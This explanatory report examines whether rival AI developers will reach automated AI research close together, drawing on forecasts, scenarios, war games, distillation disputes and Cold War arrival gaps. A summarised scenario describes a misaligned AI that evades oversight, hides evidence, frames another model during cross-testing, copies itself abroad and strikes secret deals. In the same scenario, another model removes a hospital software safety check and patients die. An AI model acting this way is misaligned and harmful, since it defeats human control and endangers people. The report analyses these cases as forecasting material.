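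A writer trying to describe the most likely future can still leave out likely events. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, so a writer who always follows the best guess will never include it. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). A writer could leave out changes in the lead for the same reason. A story in which the same company stays ahead every month may match the best guess for each month and still be wrong about the whole period.

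Counting experts' opinions has similar problems. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed. Of the 25 who agreed, ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. This is a reasonable way to collect arguments, but the share of such a group that expected a near-tie would be a poor estimate of how likely one is.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project give probabilities for dates and for the length of takeoff, but Lifland gives no figure for his view that the race will probably be closer than in AI 2027. His December 2025 odds on the length of takeoff provide a partial answer, with about a 70 percent chance that getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes a year or more. If a second developer reaches the automated coder less than a year after the leader, then by Lifland's odds there is at least a 70 percent chance that it gets there before the leader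 reaches superintelligence.

That figure assumes that the leader does nothing to stop the follower, and that the length of the passage does not depend on how close the race is. It also does not account for how likely a second developer is to be within a year of the leader. The models released in late 2026 suggest that several companies are well within a year, so on Lifland's odds some overlap looks more likely than not. The chance of a stricter near-tie, in which two developers cross the automation threshold within weeks or months of each other, is harder to estimate because developers whose models are equally good at coding may differ in research taste.

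## What happens in scenarios and war games that start from a near-tie?

If several developers reach the threshold together, they and their governments will have to decide quickly how to respond. Researchers have explored those decisions by writing detailed scenarios and running war games in which people play the companies and governments. In much of this work, the companies soon side with their own governments, so a race between companies becomes one between the US and China, and model theft keeps it close. The endings vary much more, from a treaty to a world war, and depend heavily on the designers' assumptions.

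### Three American companies a month apart

In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are a month behind OpenBrain. China's DeepCent starts 2027 more than six months behind, but Chinese hackers soon steal OpenBrain's newest model. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to improve security at the three American companies. None of them slows down, because each expects to lose to the other two if it does.

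The pressure even affects how the companies let their models reason. OpenBrain has its models do part of their thinking in an internal form that is more efficient than text but unreadable to people, and NeuroMorph quickly copies the idea. Elaris tries something similar but finds that misbehaviour becomes harder to catch, so it stays with readable text and loses ground as a result. By August Elaris has switched too, although it first uses NeuroMorph's research to avoid the problems it saw earlier.

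The companies also race to market. Some executives would rather give their engineers more time and keep the computing power for research. Others argue that the first company to sell will attract the money to build the next data centres, and they win. The new agents can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers, and unemployment jumps. Then a NeuroMorph model updating a hospital network's medication software removes a safety check to make the software run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and later raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent. Congress requires the companies to hand over their best models for security testing.

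In September OpenBrain produces Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It evades their oversight and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers describe their suspicions. NeuroMorph and Elaris have already discussed joining forces to beat OpenBrain, and the leak leads them to merge.

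The president then orders the two remaining companies' best models to test each other. In a week the models run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elaris's model, Elara-3, becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has hidden the clearest evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, which is enough for the president to order its shutdown. The close race helps because a leader with no near rival would have had no comparable model to test its own.

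The shutdown also leaves the US behind China for the first time, because DeepCent has used its stolen copy of Agent-4 to improve its own system. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Within about a month, the number of American competitors has fallen from three to one.

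Meanwhile, Agent-4 has spread copies of itself abroad, and more than a dozen governments start using it. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike a defensive act to slow the American intelligence explosion, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further.

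By the end of that month, the US, China and the other countries with enough computing power to matter have signed a treaty. They first shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and put inspectors in the remaining data centres. Over 2028 they install chips that can run only a new AI system built to enforce the treaty, and then replace the ban on AI development with a limit on its pace. The US government is the only one that knows the rival AI systems negotiated a second deal among themselves. That deal gives three-quarters of the resources of space to the two misaligned systems.

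The one-month gap at the start is a poor predictor of who leads later. OpenBrain is pulling away from its American rivals by August, China is ahead in November, and the US narrowly regains the lead in December. Two thefts and a government order change the ranking more than anyone's research does.

### Which way a narrow race pushes

Veld thinks the main effects of a narrow race are more pressure on companies to hurry, earlier public access to powerful models, and a wider variety of advanced AI systems.

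He expects that the pressure to hurry will make a catastrophe more likely, because each company has a reason to move computing power from safety work to making its models more capable. But he expects early deployment to help. Companies that need revenue to stay in the race will sell models they might otherwise have kept to themselves, so the public and the government will see what AI can do and demand more scrutiny. In his story, Washington reacts so strongly to the leaked memo because of the unemployment and the hospital deaths.

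He is unsure whether more variety among developers would help. With more developers, both a well-aligned system and a badly misaligned one become more likely, so the outcome depends partly on which kind tends to prevail when they meet. An aligned system benefits from making true claims about itself, because people who recognise that they are true will give it support and computing power. A misaligned system has the advantage of being able to break laws, cause harm and act without permission.

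The scenario is weak evidence on the first of these effects, the pressure to hurry, because Veld deliberately gave it little weight. His reason was that OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, already devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment, so there is little left to cut in a closer race. Two of the three companies in his own story devote more than that. A reader who thinks a lone leader would be much more careful than OpenBrain should expect a near-tie to do more damage than it does in Veld's scenario. Veld also says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, which is part of the reason Elaris succeeds at it.

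Veld also chose the ending, in which the treaty holds, largely because it was easier to model. He considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse, in which case the misaligned systems would try to take over and a world war would follow. He had tried one ending without the treaty-enforcing AI and another in which that AI served the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems, and he ended up close to the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. He does not know whether this reflects something real or a lack of imagination.

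In comments that the AI Futures Project published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He suggests that the US might instead have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. But he takes the story seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the group's tabletop exercises, war games in which a facilitator decides what each move achieves.

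### Who has played, and from what starting point

Three sets of games bear on near-ties. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes an exercise based on *AI 2027*. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues designed and ran a game called Intelligence Rising, which they report on in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation.

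| Game | Runs | Players | Gap at the start | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 exercise | More than 30 | 8 to 14 per game; past players include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists | Very small: China has stolen the leading US model | Usually with superintelligence; in a few cases with a world war |
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | Usually 8 to 12; in at least 25 games, most worked in AI or were training to | Not stated, though US companies have more research talent | Often with several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the last turn; attacks by the runner-up in "quite a few" games |
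| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 in RAND's standard format, all on the US side | Up to 12 months, if a Chinese programme keeps to schedule | With advice to the president; nobody plays out the consequences |

The AI 2027 exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy. The designers chose that date because they think it is the last point in their scenario they can predict at all reliably. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures. Every game includes cyberattacks, and some include an invasion of Taiwan. In others, the governments hardly react and power passes to the leading company. The group has not published how many games produce a treaty, so Kokotajlo's "quite often" is the best available estimate.

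### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, before knowing what the others have done, every team divides its research effort among possible advances and chooses up to two other actions, some of them secret. The goal is "radically transformative AI", which in the game means either an agent with general intelligence or a set of AI services that together are about as powerful.

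The facilitators summarise a common result as "winners take all rather than winner takes all", because more than one team often gets there on the final turn. This is only limited support for a near-tie. Two turns cover four years, so teams that arrive on the same turn could be almost two years apart, a very large gap by the standards of *AI 2027*. The rules also help followers catch up. All teams can use a breakthrough that one of them publishes, and facilitators sometimes introduce a breakthrough themselves as an independent discovery.

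The players' behaviour as the end approaches is more informative. The Chinese government and company teams often act as one without being told to, even sitting at the same table, while the American government usually has to bargain for its companies' help. Late in the game, China tends to nationalise its company, while the US tends to partner with its own. Theft of models or research secrets is among the most common events in all the games. It can let a trailing bloc catch up on the last turn, after the leader has spent years thinking it was safely ahead.

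In quite a few games, the runner-up attacks to stop the leader from finishing, usually by cyberattack or military force, and in a few it uses nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up feels justified because, without a treaty protecting its independence, a rival's success looks like a threat to its existence. The games made them more worried about a war over AI.

Last-minute deals usually fail. When the teams agree to slow down or to develop the technology together, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheats. The games that end best have several years of trust-building and an agreement with strong verification. In some of them, the players pause development before reaching the most advanced systems.

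In almost every game, the facilitator offers a team that has such a system the option of delaying deployment because of safety concerns. No team has ever taken it, even though many of the players came from groups already worried about AI risk. Perhaps people who understand the danger still cannot resist finishing first. But a team that delays on the last turn gives up its chance to win and has no later turns in which to benefit from its caution, so the result may exaggerate how reckless the same people would be in real life.

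These failed deals seem to conflict with Kokotajlo's experience of frequent treaties. Preparation may explain part of the difference. Veld notes that the verification measures in his story work only because people invested in them beforehand, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators found that a hurried agreement is a poor substitute for one that took years. The facilitators of the two games may also judge similar proposals differently.

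European exercises give some reason to side with the sceptics on speed. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that players needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. In Veld's scenario, less than four weeks pass between the drone strike and the signing of a treaty that closes most of the world's AI data centres.

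### How American officials might read a near-tie

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. Two Moonshots is the closest of its published exercises to a near-tie. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. On the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

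The players have no proof of either claim, so they must decide how far to believe a Chinese schedule and an American company that wants help. Predd and colleagues found that the players' advice depended mainly on how much they thought arriving first would be worth. Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The same gap could therefore lead to very different policies, depending on the players.

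A second RAND exercise suggests that a government might also misjudge who is attacking it. The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, which later turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times for another *Infinite Potential* report and found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise did not involve a near-tie, but the problem would be worse in one, because a government that expected a close rival to attack might blame that rival for an AI system's actions.

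RAND's format shows how Americans argue about such a crisis, but not how China would respond. Over two hours and two turns, players act as senior national security officials, and they finish by recommending a course of action. Rich Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen.

### How far to trust the games

Designers build many of the apparent findings into these games. The AI 2027 exercise cannot show that theft produces a near-tie, because every game begins after the theft. In Intelligence Rising, companies outpace governments partly because the designers set up the game so that this happens unless governments act early. Each team that reaches the most advanced AI also makes a separate dice roll for safety, and a single failure leads to a bad ending for everyone, so the rules make the danger rise with the number of teams that get there,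 whatever the players do.

Players also know they are in a game. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that games give people a strong bias towards action that is missing in real life. A real president can wait for more information or send a proposal back to the lawyers, but a player with four hours wants something to happen. Players also risk no lives when they bluff. They know roughly when the game will end, which weakens the main reason for keeping a promise, and many of the broken agreements and attacks in Intelligence Rising come in the closing minutes.

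The results also depend on who plays. Most Intelligence Rising sessions took place in Britain, the US or online, and the players were mainly American and European. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the US, but this reflects Western players' beliefs about the Chinese government, and the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals are accurate. The game also doesn't include start-ups and open-weight developers as full participants, so a late entrant cannot upset a race between the four teams.

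The published frequencies are rough. Three facilitators who designed and ran Intelligence Rising wrote up the games from memory, aided by forms that covered only 17 of the 43 games. They report that things happened "often" or in "quite a few" games and seldom give numbers. The AI Futures Project's games are not independent of its scenarios. More than a dozen games informed *AI 2027*, and the later games start from that story, so a treaty in a game adds little support to the treaty in Veld's scenario.

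The games can still be useful. The War on the Rocks article argues that their value, especially when people play them only once or twice, lies partly in how players reach their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the runner-up feared for its independence. Governments could examine that motive and perhaps reduce it, though the game doesn't establish how often it would lead to war.

To learn how the size of the gap affects the outcome, researchers would have to keep the rules the same and randomly assign groups to games in which the leader starts one month, six months or a year ahead. None of the published results described here makes that comparison. If the runner-up attacked in 20 percent of games at one gap and 40 percent at another, researchers would need about 80 games at each gap to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is far more games than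 any of these published studies includes, but an organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations could do it.

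## What keeps rival AI developers in step?

The gap between AI developers has stayed fairly small for years, even though their budgets differ enormously and they hide much of their work. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The leading American companies seem to be closer to one another than that.

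### The same chips, papers, data and investors

Most leading developers depend on a short chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. When a new generation of chips goes on sale, several rivals can make a similar jump at about the same time. The chain reaches into China too, despite American export controls. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of these chips but not remote access to them.

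Developers also read the same papers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on "test-time compute", or letting a model work on a question for longer before it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to rely on the idea.

The developers' training data also overlap, because they have all relied heavily on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of that text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. A shortage would affect every developer at about the same time.

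Some investors have a stake in more than one competitor. Alibaba funds Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Alibaba introduced an early version of its own large model in July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Such an investor's money helps a competitor keep competing, even if the two companies don't share technical secrets.

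Shared inputs can produce a tie without any copying. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have trained a new model in response within a few weeks. AISI explains hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any company making that general progress would develop the ability at about the same time.

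The tie was brief. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the episode shows that one developer can move ahead again without releasing a new model.

### Knowing that something works

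A developer that sees a rival succeed learns which direction is worth searching. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. In AI research, knowing that an approach works can justify committing people and computing power to it when doing so would otherwise have looked like a gamble.

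OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic took longer to release a reasoning model.

Reproducing a method is easier than matching its results. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, DeepSeek matched o1 only in May 2025, about eight and a half months after the release of o1-preview. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The well-known figure of four months is therefore a fair estimate of how long a rival took to show it could build this kind of model, but it is too short an estimate for building an equally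 good one.

R1 is also an imperfect example, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning and training on it. A cleaner example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, academics who knew little more than the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it. In a competition test, their system scored about 80 percent, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

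In the most recent comparison by Cloutier and colleagues, Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their combined benchmark score in 2026, after 4.8 months. They treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the era of reliable AI agents, one of three eras into which they divide the history of language models. They find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Another halving would cut the delay to about ten weeks, but three eras are very few to extrapolate from, and developers can train specifically for public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

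A dispute in September 2026 raised the possibility that a rumour could be enough to keep rival developers in step. On 7 September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can produce infinite values, or "blow up". Mathematicians saw this as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem, the equivalent question for fluids with friction and one of the most famous in mathematics. The next day OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

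Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently by completely different means. However, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to the pair's. According to OpenAI's account in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September. Buckmaster's account would mean that news of a rival's progress helped OpenAI reach a historic result in about a week, while Bubeck's would mean that two groups were ready to make the same advance at the same time.

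### Copying

Distillation goes further than a demonstration, because the follower trains its model on the leader's answers. It can happen quickly. In November 2024, two months after o1-preview appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 of o1's answers to build a bilingual training set for one of Alibaba's models. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which also found that distillation had become mainstream industrial practice in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

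On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies said these companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, using many accounts and platforms to avoid detection. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

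The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is weaker than saying the government directed them. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

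China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common practice by which models learn from one another, said American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The borrowing does run both ways to some extent. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on open Chinese models.

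The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official who knew about talks with Chinese regulators in July told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent researchers are mostly closer to the second view. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined an earlier accusation by Anthropic in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million, but DeepSeek for only about 150,000, which Lambert considers too few to matter much. He estimates that the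 MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would be substantial, since one of the main training sets for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, and a rival's answers can't replace a model's own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI gives distillation slightly more weight. It tentatively estimates that distillation can let a developer approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

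Kimi K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell how much of a model's ability comes from copying a rival's. The agencies listed Fable 5 among the models Moonshot had used to train its Kimi models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, and the US government had temporarily placed it under export controls. The agencies may have evidence that Lambert hasn't seen, but the timing makes it unlikely that copying Fable 5 explains most of Kimi K3's ability.

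People carry ideas between companies too. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, for example, and Meta hired heavily from its rivals in 2025. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much overall, because the richest companies can also hire the followers' best people. Ideas can also spread through theft, as they did in the case of the Soviet atomic bomb. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

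### Simultaneous discovery

Near-ties were common in science and technology long before AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries seem to have had a single discoverer because others working on the same problem gave up when they saw the result in print. AI companies have less reason to give up, since the second company to build a capable model can still sell it.

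One explanation, from Ogburn and Thomas, is that inventions depend on the knowledge and tools already available, so once those are in place, several people are likely to take the next step at about the same time. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* describes a recent case that fits this well. Two teams used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to solve the same open problem in quantum cryptography, and they submitted their papers three hours apart. They took different approaches, which suggests that the new tool mattered more than any particular idea.

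The other explanation is chance. If enough people are searching, some of them will find the same thing even without a common cause. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples would have no hand on them, 368 would have one, and the other 264 would have two or more.

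Ripeness and pure chance both predict many duplicated discoveries, but ripeness also predicts that the duplicates will come close together in time. Under pure chance, the second discovery might come years after the first.

### How large a gap to expect

Suppose first that only chance is at work. There are n developers, and in any month each has the same small probability of crossing the automation threshold, whatever the others do and however long it has been trying. If λ is the rate at which each developer arrives, its average wait is 1/λ. Once one developer has crossed, n − 1 are left, and together they arrive at a rate of (n − 1)λ. The expected gap between the first and second arrivals is therefore:

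expected gap = 1/((n − 1)λ)

With four developers and an average wait of 24 months each, the gap averages 24/3 = 8 months. With seven developers it would average 4 months, so having more developers shortens the gap even if they learn nothing from each other.

A demonstration effect shortens the gap further. If the first success makes each remaining developer three times as likely to succeed in any month, the average gap for four developers falls from eight months to about 2.7.

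The ripeness explanation calls for a different calculation. Suppose that progress in chips, data and published research sets a shared date, and that each developer arrives a little before or after it for reasons of its own, such as a failed training run or a good hire. If these private delays follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and are independent of each other, the average gap between two developers is:

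expected gap = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

The shared date doesn't affect the gap, because it moves both arrivals by the same amount. If one developer is two months early and the other is one month late, they are three months apart whether the shared date is in 2028 or 2035. The difference between the two private delays has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a bell-curve quantity centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives an average gap of 2σ/√π, which is 3.4 months when σ is three months.

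The gaps vary a lot around their averages, so the table also gives the chance of a gap shorter than one month or three months. The last row covers the case where one developer has a built-in lead of seven months, the average American lead over China in Epoch AI's data.

| Assumptions | Average gap | Chance of less than 1 month | Chance of less than 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone: four developers, average wait of 24 months | 8 months | 12% | 31% |
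| Shared date: two developers, σ of 3 months | 3.4 months | 19% | 52% |
| Shared date: two developers, σ of 3 months, one with a 7-month lead | 7.2 months | 5% | 16% |

The shared-date model is probably more realistic. In the chance model, a company that has worked on automation for two years is no closer to the threshold than one that started yesterday, which makes little sense when each AI model builds on the last. The near-simultaneous results from Mythos and GPT-5.5 are also what a shared date would produce. But the σ of three months is only an illustration, because nobody has crossed the threshold yet and there are no arrival dates to estimate it from.

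Based on the table, a near-tie between American companies seems much more likely than one between the US and China, as long as the American lead persists. In the last row, the follower still has about a 5 percent chance of arriving first. But the calculation treats the private delays as independent, and a theft or leak would bring the two dates closer.

### What could pull the leaders apart

Computing power is the most obvious candidate for what keeps rivals in step. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies have partly made up for this with efficient methods and distillation, but making up for it will be harder once AI systems do the research. A developer with ten times the computing power could then run about ten times as many AI researchers and would have more capacity for their experiments. Epoch AI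 thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if it stopped chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from stricter US controls, so its estimate deserves some caution. On 16 November 2026 Washington moved toward such controls by announcing further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

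These differences matter less among the leading American companies, which can all buy or build advanced chips. One of these companies is more likely to pull ahead because of something it keeps secret.

While a developer keeps a new model private, followers can't distil it, and they can't learn from its success unless they hear about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, about 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Kimi K3 arrived five weeks after Fable 5, which made the race look extremely close, because analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that level until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Measured from the supposed end of Mythos's training to Kimi K3's release, the gap was about five months.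 Moonshot must also have finished Kimi K3 some time before releasing it, so the true gap is between five weeks and five months.

A company close to the threshold would have more reason than usual to hold back a model from release, because chips that are serving customers can't run automated researchers. OpenAI used an unreleased model, which it called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, for its Navier–Stokes proof.

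Secrecy would matter most if one developer made a breakthrough that left no visible clue about how it worked. With o1, rivals could see that the model reasoned at length, and years of published research had suggested the same approach. But a better method for choosing experiments might be visible only as a series of unusually good models, so rivals would know they were falling behind but not why. Cloutier and colleagues find that each era of language models began with one company jumping ahead before the others worked out what it had done. If such a jump happened just before the threshold, two companies that had been level for years could reach it months apart.

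Even a follower that learned the method immediately would need time to use it. A new training run could take months, and the leader would make further progress during that time. The follower might avoid some of the delay by improving a model it already had, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, but nobody knows how much that would help.

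## How close together were arrivals in Cold War technology races?

Arrival dates are known for Cold War technology races but not yet for the race to automate AI research. Between 1945 and 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build many of the same weapons and spacecraft, and the second country arrived three weeks to five years after the first.

| Technology | First arrival | Second arrival | Gap in months | Gap under another definition |
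|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 | |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 37 | 9, counting the Soviet test of 12 August 1953 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), first full-range flight | USSR, 21 August 1957 | US, 28 November 1958 | 15 | 4, with the US first, counting entry into service |
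| Satellite | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 | |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 1 | 10, counting only flights into orbit |
| Reconnaissance satellite, first to return film | US, 18 August 1960 | USSR, 26 April 1962 | 20 | |
| Ballistic missile fired from a submerged submarine | US, 20 July 1960 | USSR, 10 September 1960 | 2 | 58, with the USSR first, counting launches from the surface |
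| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, entry into service | US, June 1970 | USSR, 1975 | About 60 | |

The median gap is about 18 months, and three of the eight gaps are under six months. With the alternative definitions, the median is 15 months and two gaps are under six months. The overall results are fairly similar, although changing a definition can turn a near-tie into a gap of several years.

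The gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs depends heavily on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The American device of November 1952 used a fission explosion to set off a separate stage of fusion fuel. The Soviet device of August 1953 wrapped layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission bomb, and most of its energy came from fission. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955. The gap is nine months if any sizeable fusion reaction counts and 37 months if only the two-stage design does. The Soviet Union might even come first if only usable weapons count, because the 1952 American device was the size of a small building, while the 1953 Soviet one could fit in a bomber.

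The two-month gap for submarines also understates the Soviet lag. The Soviet launch in September 1960 was an experiment with a modified older missile. The first Soviet missile designed for underwater launch entered service in 1963, about 30 months after the first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol.

Bostrom's table of strategic technology races in *Superintelligence* covers six of these eight technologies, omitting reconnaissance satellites and submarine missiles. He gives gaps of 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for ICBMs and 60 for multiple warheads, and he warns that the figures are very approximate. His definitions are inconsistent. For the fusion bomb, he lists the Soviet test of 1953 but measures the gap to the one in 1955. For human spaceflight, he counts the first American flight,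 which lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. For missiles, he counts deployment instead of the first flight. Requiring an orbit and counting first flights would leave only one of his three near-ties, the satellite. His conclusion that lags of a few months to a few years are typical would still hold.

### Why the Soviet bomb took four years

The physicist Igor Kurchatov was already running a Soviet atomic project during the Second World War, with help from spies in the American one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the work there. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, he suggested promising ideas at meetings and left the other physicists to do their own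 research on them.

Espionage alone did not lead the Soviet Union to start a large programme. Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project by the summer of 1945 but felt no urgency, even just before the first American test. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the spies, did not fully trust what they sent him. The destruction of Hiroshima led Stalin to authorise a crash programme immediately, according to The New York Review of Books, and to let Kurchatov have anything he asked for.

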